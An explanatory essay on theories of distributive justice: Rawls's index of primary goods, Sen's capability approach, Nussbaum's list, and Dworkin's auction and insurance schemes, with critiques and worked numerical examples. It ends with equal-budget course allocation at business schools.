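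This answers part of Arrow's objection. Two observers who disagree about Ben's utility may be disagreeing about a fact that neither can check. By contrast, a parliament that values a point of authority at £1,500 has made a decision that it can defend or change. But it has still decided whose priorities count, and Rawls offered little guidance on how to choose between £1,000 and £2,000. In 1993 he wrote that the index problem would be insoluble unless people's plans of life required roughly the same kinds of primary goods. Even then, people can need those goods in very different proportions.

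### Impossibility results for the index

Arrow's theorem about voting suggests a further difficulty, because an evaluator can treat each primary good as Arrow treated a voter. In place of voters' rankings of outcomes, the evaluator has one ranking of bundles by income, another by authority and another by the bases of self-respect.

| | Income | Authority | Bases of self-respect |
|---|---|---|---|
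| Bundle P | Most | Middle | Least |
| Bundle Q | Middle | Least | Most |
| Bundle R | Least | Most | Middle |

P beats Q on two goods out of three, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two, so counting goods produces a cycle just as counting votes did. By Arrow's theorem, any rule that uses only these rankings and meets his other conditions must settle every comparison by the same good.

In *Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Plott (1978) presented an impossibility result for Rawls's theory. Ten years later Douglas Blair used social choice methods to ask which ways of combining primary goods were consistent with Rawls's own argument. He found only very simple ones, in which the goods differ radically in importance. Blair thought such methods unattractive. If income always decided and authority only broke ties, for example, one extra pound would outweigh any amount of authority.

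The voting argument depends on limiting the information the rule may use. Income is measured in pounds, so an evaluator can ask how many pounds would make up for a lost point of authority, and a fixed answer removes the cycle. But that answer has to come from somebody's preferences or from a moral judgement, so the evaluator faces the same choice as in the example of the two economies.

Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, agreed that Rawls had not adequately explained how to construct the index, and proposed a version of the difference principle that does not need one. It relies on a partial ordering of people's prospects, which can leave some pairs unranked. Leaving them unranked is more honest than choosing an arbitrary weight, but a country choosing between the two economies might get no answer.

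### Illness and disability

After the wine drinker, Arrow gave the example of a person with haemophilia, a condition in which blood does not clot normally. This person needed about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people, and the need could not be blamed on poor self-discipline. Arrow argued that if equal income does not make this person as well off as others, Rawls has to add health to his list of primary goods, and someone must then weigh health against wealth. Sen soon broadened the objection, charging that Rawls had made a fetish of goods.

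In 1982 Rawls set special medical needs aside by assuming that everyone's physical and mental capacities lie within a "normal range", so that all can cooperate fully in society throughout their lives. He hoped that legislators could deal with ordinary medical needs, and that the solution would extend to harder cases. He conceded that if this approach failed even for ordinary needs, he might have to give up the idea of primary goods.

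Rawls replied more fully in a restatement of his theory published in 2001. Legislators, unlike the people who choose the principles, know how common each illness is and what its treatment costs. The index covers what people in a given social position can expect over a lifetime, and it can include public services as well as cash. Two people can therefore have equal expected shares but receive very different amounts. Suppose one person in a thousand will need £10,000 of treatment a year. Guaranteed care adds £10 a year to everyone's expected share, although the person who needs it receives £10,000 and the others receive nothing.

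This also limits what a society must spend on medical care. Arrow had worried that giving priority to the worst-off would oblige a country to impoverish itself to keep some people barely alive. But Rawls's worst-off are a social group with poor lifetime prospects, not necessarily the sickest individuals. In Rawls's view, legislators should extend care until further spending would lower that group's overall expectations, for example by taking money from schools. They should treat care as most urgent when it restores people to normal life as cooperating members of society.

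Rawls's reply seems good enough for treatable illness, and it covers Arrow's patient. But someone still has to weigh health against wealth. Rawls left that to legislators, who are to balance the claims of people at each stage of life as if one person were going to live through every stage.

Ada's case is a harder test. She and Ben have the same income and legal rights, so on Rawls's measure they are equally well off, although he can catch a bus and she cannot. In his reply, Rawls drew a line at the minimum capacities a person needs to be a fully cooperating member of society. Ada has a job, which suggests that she is above it. Rawls held that differences in capacity above the line don't need to be measured, because fair institutions give everyone the chance to develop and use the capacities they have. If Ada is below the line, his reply does not cover her, because it concerns people who fall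 below it temporarily through illness or accident, and medicine cannot restore her ability to walk. He did not deal with people whose disabilities permanently prevent them from cooperating in the normal way, although he thought it obvious that society has duties to them.

Rawls's theory leaves room to help Ada. Public services can count towards the index, and fair equality of opportunity might require that she can reach jobs across the city. But legislators who vote for ramps on these grounds must first notice that the same bus service is worth less to Ada than to Ben, and the list of primary goods does not include what a person can do with a good. Rawls answered that he had drawn up the list with people's capacities in mind, above all the two powers of citizens, but Ada has both powers and still cannot board the bus.

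## Capabilities, or what people are able to do and be, from 1979

In his lecture "Equality of What?", Sen gave the name *capability* to what a person could do or be if they chose to. Ben can catch a bus that Ada cannot board, so he has a capability she lacks. Sen reached the idea by describing a disabled person whose claim to help seems plain, and arguing that neither utility nor primary goods, nor any mixture of the two, could explain that claim.

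### Dividing an income between two people

Suppose A and B share 100 units of income. A has a disability and gets half as much utility as B from any given income. If B's utility is √b, the square root of B's income, then A's is ½√a.

A utilitarian moves money until one more unit would add the same utility for either person. It would add 1/(4√a) for A and 1/(2√b) for B. These are equal when b is four times a, so A gets 20 and B gets 80. A is worse off in two ways, getting less utility from the same income and also receiving less income. Sen did not claim that disability always lowers the benefit of extra money. A utilitarian would favour A if an extra unit did more for A than for B, but utilitarianism does not guarantee that it will.

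Equal utility requires ½√a to equal √b, which gives A 80 and B 20. If income is the only primary good that varies, Rawls's difference principle gives each 50, because it does not adjust for the disability.

Sen then supposes that A is cheerful, perhaps by temperament, or from low expectations, or from faith in a reward after death. If this adds about 3.54 to A's utility at every income, A's utility matches B's when they split the money equally, so equal utility now requires an equal split instead of a larger share for A. The utilitarian division stays the same, because the addition does not change what A gains from one more unit of income.

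| Rule | Division (A / B) | Division if A is cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total utility | 20 / 80 | 20 / 80 |
| Equal utility | 80 / 20 | 50 / 50 |
| Equal primary goods | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Equal capability | 65 / 35 | 65 / 35 |

None of the first three rules gives a cheerful A more than half, and neither can a compromise between them. Anyone who still thinks A should get extra help needs another reason. Sen's reason was *basic capabilities*, such as being able to move about, meet one's nutritional needs, have clothing and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. Suppose getting about costs A 30 units for a wheelchair and taxis, and costs B nothing. If A gets 65 and B gets 35, both can get about and have 35 left for everything else, regardless of how either of them feels.

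Strict equality would be harsh if A's mobility cost 90, because A would get 95 and B only 5, leaving each with 5 to live on. Sen did not insist on strict equality, and pointed out that an evaluator could also add capabilities up or give priority to whoever has least. He called equality of basic capability a partial guide to one part of morality.

### The charge of fetishism

Sen thought Rawls had treated goods as if they were a person's advantage, when advantage is a relationship between a person and goods. He called this an element of "fetishism". Welfarists avoid this mistake, since utility is one of the things goods do for people, but they look only at a person's mental reaction. Capability lies between the goods and the reaction. It concerns what a person can do with a wheelchair, as distinct from owning one or being pleased with it.

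Rawls had worried that hard cases such as disability could "distract our moral perception" by arousing pity for people whose lives are far from our own. Sen replied that leaving disability out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. The problem extends well beyond hard cases, because people's needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and even body size. Baujard and Gilardone note in *Sen is not a capability theorist* (2015) that a pregnant woman needs more calories and calcium than other women to be equally well fed.

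Sen allowed that primary goods might be quite a good measure if people were much alike. He saw capability as an extension of Rawls's own concern, because Rawls wanted citizens to have the social bases of self-respect for the sake of self-respect.

### From goods to capability sets

In his 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities*, Sen set out the steps that lead from what a person owns to what they can do.

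1. The person has a bundle of goods, x.
2. The goods have useful *characteristics*, c(x). A bicycle, for instance, can carry a rider faster than walking. These are the same whoever owns it.
3. The person uses the characteristics in some way. A *use function*, f, describes one such way and what comes of it.
4. The result is b = f(c(x)), a list of *functionings*, the things the person actually does and is. Sen called it a functioning vector, with one entry for how well nourished the person is, another for how mobile, and so on.

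Let X be all the bundles a person could obtain, and F all the use functions open to them. Their *capability set* is then

Q = { f(c(x)) : f is in F and x is in X }

which contains every combination of functionings they could reach by choosing some bundle and some way of using it.

A rise in income enlarges X. Ramps on the buses leave Ada's X unchanged but enlarge her F, because she can now use a bus ticket to travel. *Conversion factors* determine how much functioning a person can get from given goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) sorts them into three kinds, with a bicycle as the example. Whether its owner has learned to ride is a personal factor, whether custom allows women to cycle is a social one, and the state of the roads is an environmental one.

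Social factors help explain why poverty looks different in rich countries. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Sen often cites Adam Smith's observation that a country's wealth and customs affect which goods count as necessities. Smith's example was a linen shirt, which a labourer in his day needed to appear in public without shame. People in different countries may need different goods to achieve this same functioning.

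The definition uses *combinations* of functionings because a person may be able to achieve each of two things but not both. Suppose food and housing cost 25 units, and an equal split gives A and B 50 each. A can pay 30 to get about or 25 for food and housing, but can't pay the 55 needed for both. B can do both and have 25 left. A survey with separate questions about mobility and food would show that A could have either, but not that A can't have both. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the similar case of a poor single parent who could earn enough to feed the children or stay at home to look after them.

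### Pogge's defence of resources

The philosopher Thomas Pogge, a former student of Rawls, argued in 2002 that people who compare resources, or resourcists, can accommodate much of this. The bus has steps because people designed it that way, so a resourcist can object that the city has spent public money on a service built for some citizens' bodies and not for others', leaving Ada with less than an equal share of a public good. A resourcist can also condemn customs that keep women from using what they own.

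On Pogge's account, capability theorists and resourcists disagree about natural disadvantages that remain when institutions have taken everyone's needs into account even-handedly. If the buses have ramps and A still needs 30 units for equipment, Sen's measure supports giving A more, while Pogge denies that justice requires compensation for a natural difference as such. He also objected that, to justify the payment, officials would have to judge that some people's natural endowments are worse overall, which the recipients might well find insulting. A resourcist can accept that people differ in endless ways without ranking those differences.

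The insult is a real risk, but paying for a wheelchair requires only the judgement that A cannot get about without one. Pogge's reply about the buses runs into the same difficulty as Rawls's, since an evaluator can show that Ada has a smaller share of the service only by looking at what she can do with it. The dispute over natural disadvantage is harder to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Pogge among the critics whose objections capability theorists have not fully answered. It adds that the comparison with Rawls is difficult because primary goods are one part of a complete theory of political justice, whereas capability is a general measure of how people are faring.

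### Fasting, starving and midfare

A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may be equally malnourished. Their functionings are alike in that respect, but the person fasting could choose to eat. Sen's case for measuring capability rests partly on this difference and partly on respect for people's choices. A government that aimed at functionings would have a reason to make the fasting person eat, while one that aimed at capabilities would only make sure food was available.

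But a capability can depend on what other people choose. Each of two parents might be able to take a demanding job only if the other stays at home, so crediting both with the job would overstate what the family can do. Functionings are also easier to observe than capabilities. Sen suggested a compromise, the *refined functioning*, which describes what a person does together with the alternatives they had. Fasting then counts as a different functioning from starving, because a person who fasts could have eaten.

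The egalitarian philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Sen had made an important discovery but given it the wrong name. In *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities* (1990), he agreed that an evaluator should look at something between goods and utility, such as how well nourished a person is, rather than how much food they have or how much they enjoy it. He called this *midfare*. Goods often produce midfare by giving people capabilities, but they can also produce it directly, so "capability" covers only part of what goods do for people. A baby whose parents feed it, for example, becomes well nourished without exercising any ability to choose.

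Cohen added that Sen's language suggested an "athletic" image of the person. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, explains this image as the idea that life is valuable only so far as people actively choose most aspects of it. Sen replied in a chapter that followed Cohen's in a book from UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's development economics institute. He argued that a public campaign that rids a region of malaria increases people's freedom even though they do nothing themselves, because it lets them live as they would choose to.

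The reply works for adults who would choose to avoid malaria. It works much less well for babies and people with advanced dementia, because they cannot make such choices. Most people think they should still be well fed, so an evaluator probably has to count their functionings and accept Cohen's point that being nourished has value apart from being able to choose it.

### Wellbeing and agency

People also pursue aims other than their own good. Someone might give up a promising career to campaign for global justice, and end up living in a dangerous place on an irregular income. Their *wellbeing* has fallen, but they have succeeded as an *agent*, a person with goals and values of their own. Sen applied this distinction between wellbeing and agency to both achievement and freedom. Wellbeing freedom is the opportunity to live well, and agency freedom is the opportunity to bring about whatever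 one values.

More agency freedom can therefore leave a person worse off, as when the campaigner gains the chance to go abroad and takes it. It also follows that no account of wellbeing, however broad, includes everything Sen wanted to count. Blackorby and colleagues had proposed treating capability as part of a welfarist's "utility". As Baujard and Gilardone point out, Sen argued in lectures in 1984 that wellbeing is not a sufficient basis for judging outcomes, even when it is defined by functionings and capabilities. For example, a policy could improve a woman's life on every such measure while overriding her own goals.

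### Ranking without a full set of weights

Capability sets contain many different things, so the index problem that Arrow raised for primary goods returns. Sen acknowledged this in 1979. In *The Standard of Living* (1985), he separated the question of which things have value from that of how much value each has. Knowing which things have value is enough to rank two lives when one has more of some valuable thing and no less of any other. Sen called the resulting ranking the *dominance partial ordering*.

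Ben ranks above both Ada and Cora by dominance, but those two are unranked because each is ahead of the other in one respect. The Pareto principle applies the same reasoning to people's utilities, and Sen objected only to applying it to utilities alone. When capabilities are the measure, Ben's unsatisfied taste for wine gives him no claim, unless the evaluator also counts the capability to be happy.

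A society can often rank two people's lives without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose Ada scores 2 out of 10 for mobility and 8 for warmth, while Cora scores 8 and 3. If a point of mobility is worth w points of warmth, Ada's total is 2w + 8 and Cora's is 8w + 3. Ada is worse off whenever w is above about 0.83, so citizens who put w anywhere between 1 and 3 can agree that she is worse off. If some citizens put w at 0.5, they will think Cora is worse off, and the society can't rank the pair.

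Sen expected the weights given to different capabilities to vary between societies. He also refused to endorse a fixed list of capabilities for every purpose, because he thought the people concerned should choose and weigh them through public discussion.

### Nussbaum's list

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach alongside Sen, does defend a list. It has ten headings:

- life
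- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's environment

Nussbaum argues that a life without any one of these would fall short of human dignity, and that every government should guarantee each citizen a minimum level, or threshold, of all ten. She keeps the headings abstract so that each country can work out the details, and she leaves the list open to revision. Ada's trouble getting about would come under bodily integrity, which for Nussbaum includes moving freely from place to place. Cora's cold home would come under bodily health, regardless of her contentment.

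Nussbaum holds that the ten capabilities are too different in kind for anyone to trade one against another, so her list needs no weights. That protects people from a government that offers them play in place of health, but it gives a poor government little guidance. If the city can afford ramps or heating grants but not both, then under her list the city will fail either Ada or Cora, and she gives no reason to prefer one failure to the other. Nussbaum describes her theory as partial, and she does not say what justice requires once everyone has reached the thresholds.

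### The charge of perfectionism

*Perfectionism* is the view that some ways of living are objectively better than others, whatever the people living them think, and that governments may act on this. Critics say that any list of capabilities theorists draw up is perfectionist. The political philosopher Ian Carter argues that such lists are also paternalist. Baujard and Gilardone illustrate his argument with an official who includes having a job on the list but not caring for a sick mother. Policy then makes jobs easier to get and caring harder, which steers people towards jobs even if nobody forces them to take one.

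Sen usually describes capabilities as freedoms to do and be what people "have reason to value". The Stanford Encyclopedia reports three readings of this description, which would lead to different conclusions about Cora if she had come to think a warm home unimportant.

- If people have reason to value whatever they have themselves reasoned to be valuable, and Cora has thought the matter through, her cold home is no deprivation.
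- If they have reason to value what they *would* value after proper reflection or public debate, the answer depends on what Cora would then conclude.
- If they have reason to value whatever is objectively valuable, Cora is deprived, and the evaluator has overruled her.

The difficulty arises less often than critics suggest, because being content without something is different from not valuing it. Sen saw nothing puzzling in a person saying that they still value something but have learned to be happy without it. If that describes Cora, an evaluator can count her cold home as a loss by her own standards. The evaluator has to choose between Cora's judgement and another only when hardship has changed her values as well as her mood. Researchers have found it hard to establish how often that happens.

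Baujard and Gilardone think Sen escapes Carter's charge because he wants the people affected to help decide what counts. Participation makes the process fairer, but a majority can leave caring for relatives off the list just as an official can, and the woman who wants to look after her mother may be outvoted.

### Whether Sen has a capability theory of justice

Many readers have waited for Sen to complete his theory with a list of capabilities, a set of weights and a rule for combining different people's capabilities. When an interviewer asked about this, he said, "I'm not a capability theorist!" He called the demand to operationalise capability a category mistake, like asking Mill to operationalise liberty. He had pointed to the kind of fact evaluators should look at, and he thought France and the United States might reasonably reach different conclusions about which capabilities mattered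 most.

Baujard and Gilardone conclude that capability was a step in Sen's argument against welfarism, and that his own theory of justice is about public reasoning. They cite the end of the 1979 lecture, where Sen said that his main thesis, that utility and primary goods are inadequate, would stand even if readers rejected basic capability equality. They also argue that citizens who reasoned together might choose another measure, such as freedoms combined with a minimum level of utility, and that Sen would have no grounds to object.

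Sen's later work fits this reading. *The Idea of Justice* (2009) describes three children who each claim a flute. Anne can play it, Bob is poor and has no other toys, and Carla made it. Sen argued that each has a serious claim, and he did not use capability to decide between them. In a review of the book, the political scientist Ian Shapiro was disappointed that Sen had not tried to do so.

Baujard and Gilardone explain why Sen left his approach unfinished, but a planner who accepts their explanation still has no ranking when public discussion ends in disagreement. Anyone who wants a capability theory of justice must also decide how far people should be held responsible for the consequences of their own choices, which capability theorists have discussed remarkably little, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. For example, the calculation that gives A 65 and B 35 would be the same if A had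 become disabled in a motorcycle race that B had sensibly declined to enter.

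## Dworkin's equality of resources, from 1981

Sen's split of 65 and 35 takes no account of how A came to be disabled, but the legal and political philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought a theory of equality should. In the first of two essays published in 1981, he argued against equalising welfare, mainly because that would give more to people with expensive tastes. In the second, he proposed *equality of resources*, under which people's shares should reflect their choices and ambitions but not their talents, disabilities or family background. Brouwer and Kloeg (2024), in *Luck egalitarianism*, call these essays the first account of the view that nobody should be worse off through no choice or fault of their own.

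### The island auction

Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who want to divide an uninhabited island's resources equally. They hold an auction in which each survivor gets the same number of clamshells to use as money, because giving everyone the same amount of everything would ignore that they want different things.

The result must pass the *envy test*, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. "Envy" here refers to a preference, not an emotion. Dworkin took the idea from economics. Duncan Foley and Hal Varian had developed it there, according to the *Editors' Note* to a 1985 essay about his theory.

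Suppose two survivors have 100 clamshells each, and the island has 10 crates of fish and 10 of fruit. One always spends 80 clamshells on fish and 20 on fruit, and the other does the reverse. Together they spend 100 on each food, so a crate of either costs 10. Then a second fish lover arrives with 100 clamshells, but the amount of food stays the same.

| | Price of fish | Price of fruit | Each fish lover gets | The fruit lover gets |
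|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fish lover | 10 | 10 | 8 fish, 2 fruit | 2 fish, 8 fruit |
| Two fish lovers | 18 | 12 | 4.4 fish, 1.7 fruit | 1.1 fish, 6.7 fruit |

Nobody envies anyone else's bundle in either row, because every bundle costs 100 clamshells and each person could have bought any of the others. In the second row the fruit lover has 7.8 crates and each fish lover only 6.1, but Dworkin counts their shares as equal. Each fish lover wants what someone else also wants, and the price measures what others give up when one of them takes a crate. Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2023) gives the example of a tiny Manhattan apartment that could be worth as much as a large Wyoming ranch.

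The auction offers a way to weight several goods, a problem Rawls never solved. The bids set the rate of exchange between fish and fruit, so no official has to choose it. But the size of a person's share then depends on what the neighbours want. Dworkin accepted this, which is why Ben has no claim to extra money. If many people want Ben's favourite wine, he can have it only by giving up other things. Dworkin made an exception for cravings that a person wishes they did not have.

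In *Dworkin's auction*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2004) argues that Dworkin misunderstood his own device, because the auction and the envy test have no conceptual connection. If the first two survivors each took five crates of fish and five of fruit, their bundles would be identical and neither would envy the other, even without an auction. Both would prefer what they get by bidding, so the auction makes the division more *efficient*, meaning that nobody can gain further without someone else losing, but the equality comes from the survivors having equal numbers of clamshells.

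Heath adds that the auction works only under highly idealised conditions, so Dworkin was wrong to infer that equality favours markets in practice. This objection seems right, but it does not undermine the idea of measuring a share by what others give up for it. Heath himself thinks that someone can believe in equal resources without being committed to markets.

### Brute luck and option luck

Once the survivors start living on the island, some will have good harvests and others bad ones, and the division will soon fail the envy test. Dworkin separated two kinds of luck. *Option luck* is the outcome of a risk that a person should have foreseen and could have declined, such as a bet. *Brute luck* is the outcome of a risk that nobody took as a deliberate gamble, such as being hit by a meteorite. He admitted that the difference may be a matter of degree.

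Dworkin wanted to compensate people for bad brute luck but let the results of option luck stand. If one of two gamblers wins, the loser would rather have the winner's money, but both had the same resources and took the same gamble. If winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and people who enjoy taking risks could not live as they wish.

In *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, Fleurbaey (2007) objects that this argument justifies holding people responsible for gambling, but not for losing. Nobody controls whether they lose, and hardly anybody has a taste for losing. For example, a motorcyclist who takes off his helmet for a moment to feel the wind, then crashes and falls into a coma, chose only to take a small risk.

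In one of Fleurbaey's examples, with the figures rounded, everyone starts with £40,000. Cautious people keep the money. The others invest it, and three-quarters of them double it while a quarter lose everything. Dworkin would leave the lucky investors with £80,000 and the unlucky with nothing. The alternative is to pool the investors' results, which gives each of them £60,000. Pooling removes the effect of luck but still leaves investors with more than cautious people because of their choice to invest.

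Pooling is attractive for investments and for smokers' illnesses. Pooling small bets amounts to banning them, as Fleurbaey concedes, and Dworkin's defence of risky lives is strongest for such bets. His defence seems weakest for the motorcyclist, who may die if he cannot pay for an operation.

### Insurance against disability

People can turn brute luck into option luck by insuring. If two householders could have insured against earthquakes and only one did, the other's loss in an earthquake is partly the result of a choice. But no insurer will sell cover against a disability that the buyer already has.

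Dworkin therefore imagined a market in which everyone has the same money and faces the same risk of disability, and asked how much insurance the average person would buy. The government then collects the premium from everyone as a tax and pays the benefit to those who have the disability. Suppose one person in a hundred cannot walk, and the average person would have bought insurance that pays £10,000 a year. Leaving aside administrative costs, everyone pays £100 a year in tax, and Ada receives £10,000 a year.

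He used the same method for health care. Crooked Timber's *Justice in health care* (2004) explains that he asked what people would buy if they were young and planning ahead, with a fair share of wealth and a good doctor's knowledge of treatments and costs, but without knowing their own chances of falling ill. In his view, a society should try to provide what they would have bought.

Someone who never bought insurance can fairly object that an imaginary policy does not turn their bad luck into a choice. Dworkin can reply that the imaginary policy only sets the amount of compensation. A harder objection to answer is that the average policy might pay too little for a disabled person to live decently.

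### The slavery of the talented

The survivors also differ in what they can earn, and Dworkin considered auctioning their labour along with the island's goods. Brown (2010), in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, describes Dworkin's example of Adrian, who could farm very productively but would rather write poetry, and Claude, who farms badly.

Suppose the other survivors would pay 70 clamshells for Adrian's working time and 10 for Claude's. If both buy their own time at those prices, Adrian has 30 clamshells left for everything else and Claude has 90. Adrian would prefer Claude's bundle, so the division fails the envy test. Dworkin called Adrian's situation "the slavery of the talented" and left talents out of the auction. But then Claude may envy Adrian, who keeps whatever his talent earns.

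*Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes both the envy and the slavery, and argues that egalitarians cannot justify the inequality that Dworkin allows when he leaves talents out. Adrian's complaint looks rather like Ben's. Adrian wants his own time, which other people value highly, and Dworkin expects Ben to pay the price of his wine. On Brown's reading, the difference is that treating citizens as equals includes giving them enough liberty to choose their own work. If so, Dworkin relies on a principle about liberty as well as the envy test.

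The economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler had already found a related difficulty in 1974. They showed that when people have unequal skills, there may be no division of goods and leisure that is both efficient and free of envy. Suppose Adrian can grow 100 crates of food in a season and Claude can grow 10. Adrian values a season's rest as much as 90 crates, Claude values it as much as 50, and both value part of a season's rest in proportion to its length.

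1. Adrian's work produces more than his rest is worth to him, and Claude's produces less. Efficiency therefore requires Adrian to work all season and Claude to rest.
2. Adrian will envy Claude unless he gets at least 90 crates more than Claude does.
3. Claude will envy Adrian if Adrian gets more than 50 crates more.

No division of the 100 crates meets both of the last two conditions, so an egalitarian who wants efficiency must give up or weaken the envy test here.

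### Insurance against low earning power

Dworkin dealt with unequal talents through a second imaginary market, this one for insurance. The survivors know their own tastes and ambitions, but not how much their talents will earn. Each chooses a level of income to insure, and the policy pays any shortfall between that level and the most they can earn.

Suppose there are three survivors who could earn £20,000, £40,000 and £90,000, and each pays an equal share of the cost.

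| Could earn | Left after insurance, if cover is £30,000 | Left after insurance, if cover is £90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £26,667 | £50,000 |
| £40,000 | £36,667 | £50,000 |
| £90,000 | £86,667 | £50,000 |

Full cover makes everyone's income equal, but each person pays a £40,000 premium. If the third survivor can earn £90,000 only as a film star and would rather be a mechanic on £40,000, she would have to keep acting, because the premium would take a mechanic's whole wage. Dworkin thought this risk would put people off buying such high cover at a flat premium.

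Dworkin expected the insurance buyers to choose premiums that rise with actual income, so that someone who takes a lower-paid job pays less. A government that copied this arrangement would have a fairly steep progressive income tax. The tax would pay for a guarantee of a decent standard of living, though not of the average income. In 1981 Dworkin put the guarantee well above the income levels that then triggered help for the unemployed and low-paid in Britain and the United States.

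If the average policy guaranteed £20,000 and Cora could earn at most £12,000, she would receive £8,000 no matter how contented she was. If she could earn £20,000 but preferred an easier job, she would receive nothing.

Brown objects to that last rule. He imagines Jane and John, who both insure for just enough to live decently. Jane turns out to be able to earn far more than that, so she can work part-time or take a job she likes and still live decently. John can earn exactly the insured amount. If he works less or takes a more pleasant job, his income falls below a decent level and he gets no payment, because the insurer looks at what he *could* earn. Dworkin had protected the film star's freedom to choose her work but not John's.

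Brown argues that many people would pay extra for a policy based on actual earnings, because it would give them more choice of work and spare them having to prove to an official that they lack talent. When he put his examples to Dworkin at a symposium in 2001, Dworkin replied that if people would on average prefer such a policy, equality of resources would require it. The reply is consistent, but it means that whether benefits should depend on willingness to work rests on a guess about what imaginary buyers would want.

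### What a rational insurer would choose

Dworkin did not formally model either market. The economist John Roemer built such a model in 1985 and found that insurance could leave disabled people with less than an equal share.

Suppose someone has an even chance of becoming A or B in Sen's example, with utility ½√a or √b, and must decide in advance how to divide the 100 units of income. If she follows expected utility theory, she will maximise

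½ × ½√a + ½ × √b

which is half the sum that a utilitarian maximises. The same division is therefore best, with 20 for the disabled state and 80 for the other. Her expected utility is 5.6, compared with 5.3 for an equal split. She moves money away from the state in which she would be disabled because it would do less for her there. Dworkin's market has reproduced the utilitarian division that Sen objected to.

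The result depends on how much people dislike risk. In *Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer and Trannoy (2013) use a version in which disability halves the value of each unit of income instead of halving utility. A person's utility then depends on effective income, w, which for a disabled person is half of actual income.

| Utility of effective income w | Aversion to risk | Disabled / not disabled |
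|---|---|---|
| √w | Mild | 33 / 67 |
| log w | Moderate | 50 / 50 |
| −1/w | Strong | 59 / 41 |

Roemer and Trannoy argue that a theory meant to compensate disabled people should do so whatever their attitude to risk. Fleurbaey proves more generally that when people have the same prospects beforehand, a perfect insurance market always maximises the sum of their utilities afterwards. The market therefore has any fault that summing utilities has.

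The objection applies to some disabilities more than others. Suppose A's only disadvantage is the 30 units that a wheelchair and taxis cost. Someone buying insurance who has the same square-root utility and wants to be able to get about will maximise √(a − 30) + √b. She will choose 65 for the disabled state and 35 for the other, as Sen's equality of capability recommends. Fleurbaey similarly distinguishes losses of money, which markets can handle, from bad luck that lowers a person's satisfaction directly, which they cannot. Insurance would therefore serve Ada well if ramps, taxis and equipment would solve her problem, but it might fail someone in constant pain that no treatment relieves.

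Dworkin asked what insurance "prudent people, at least on average" would buy, and he expected them to secure a decent standard of living first. He had not described them as maximising expected utility. When others confronted him with Roemer's example at a 1985 conference in Halifax, he said he would not use the insurance device where it gave such a "pathological" result. Roemer and Trannoy doubt this would work, because Dworkin would need a way to identify pathological cases in advance.

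The appeal to prudence helps only if prudence means more than caution about risk. If it means ensuring that one could live decently with a disability, then the amount of cover depends largely on a judgement about what disabled people need, and the market only helps to put a price on it. Using the average buyer also raises the same difficulty as Rawls's representative member of the worst-off group. Someone who would have bought far more cover than average gets only the average amount.

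### Whether equal resources means equal welfare

Roemer (1985) also argued, in *Equality of Talent*, that the only coherent version of equality of resources implies equal welfare. In *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare*, Roemer (1986) proved that a rule for dividing resources must give everyone equal utility if it covers a wide enough range of economies and meets a set of conditions that he considered necessary for equality of resources.

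Roemer motivated the theorem with a story about Andrea and Bob, who are dividing some corn. Bob gets less satisfaction from corn because his body produces fewer endorphins, the chemicals that help people feel pleasure. Roemer reasoned that endorphins are a resource too, and that Bob is short of them through no fault of his own, so anyone who wants to equalise *all* resources should give Bob more corn. If every cause of low satisfaction counts as a missing resource, compensation stops only when satisfaction is equal. In Sen's example that would mean 80 for A and 20 for B, the reverse of what the rational insurer chose.

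Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, replied that Roemer's conditions already assume welfarism. One of them requires that nobody's *utility* fall when the total stock of resources grows, whereas someone who cares about resources would require that nobody's *bundle* shrink.

Another of Roemer's conditions applies to pairs of economies. Suppose that in one economy, once people have shared out some of the goods, each way of dividing the remaining medicine would affect their utility exactly as the same division of wine would in the other economy. The condition requires the medicine to be divided in the same way as the wine. This makes sense if only utility matters, but someone who thinks medicine is more important than wine has no reason to accept it.

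Scanlon also denied that every cause of low satisfaction is a missing resource. A person's religion may make her feel guilty, and she might have had a more cheerful one if she had been raised differently. Compensating her would treat her faith as an affliction, although she holds it because she believes it is true. He proposed basing the list of resources on interests that people share despite their different tastes, such as food, shelter, education and the opportunity to practise a religion.

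His reply shows that equality of resources need not turn into equality of welfare. But a Dworkinian still has to explain why Bob's endorphins belong on the list and the believer's guilt does not. Roemer agreed that a theory of justice has to consider which goods are involved, not only how much utility they produce.

### Equal budgets in practice

Universities use a version of the auction to allocate places on popular courses, although exactly equal budgets can make it fail. Suppose two students with 100 tokens each want the last place on a course. At any price up to 100, both will want to buy it, and above 100 neither can. If one of them has 101 tokens, only that student can buy the place at a price of 100.5.

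The economist Eric Budish proposed a mechanism in 2011 that randomly gives students nearly equal budgets. A computer then looks for course prices that make demand roughly match the number of places when each student gets the best timetable they can afford. Budish, Cachon and colleagues describe its use in *Course Match* (2017) at the Wharton School, a business school with about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses each semester. In theory, if one student prefers another's timetable, removing a single course from that timetable is enough to end the envy.

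Wharton had previously run a real auction in which students bid play money over several rounds. Such auctions encourage strategic bidding and can be both unfair and inefficient, and students disliked Wharton's. After the change, surveys found that students were much more satisfied and thought the system was much fairer. This supports Heath's view that fairness is separate from the auction itself, since the school got a fairer result by having a computer calculate the prices.

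By 2024 several business schools had made the same change, according to *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024). Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe a faster method in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*. It matches demand to places exactly and runs in under an hour on an ordinary laptop. Two of the researchers are founding directors of the company that sells the software.

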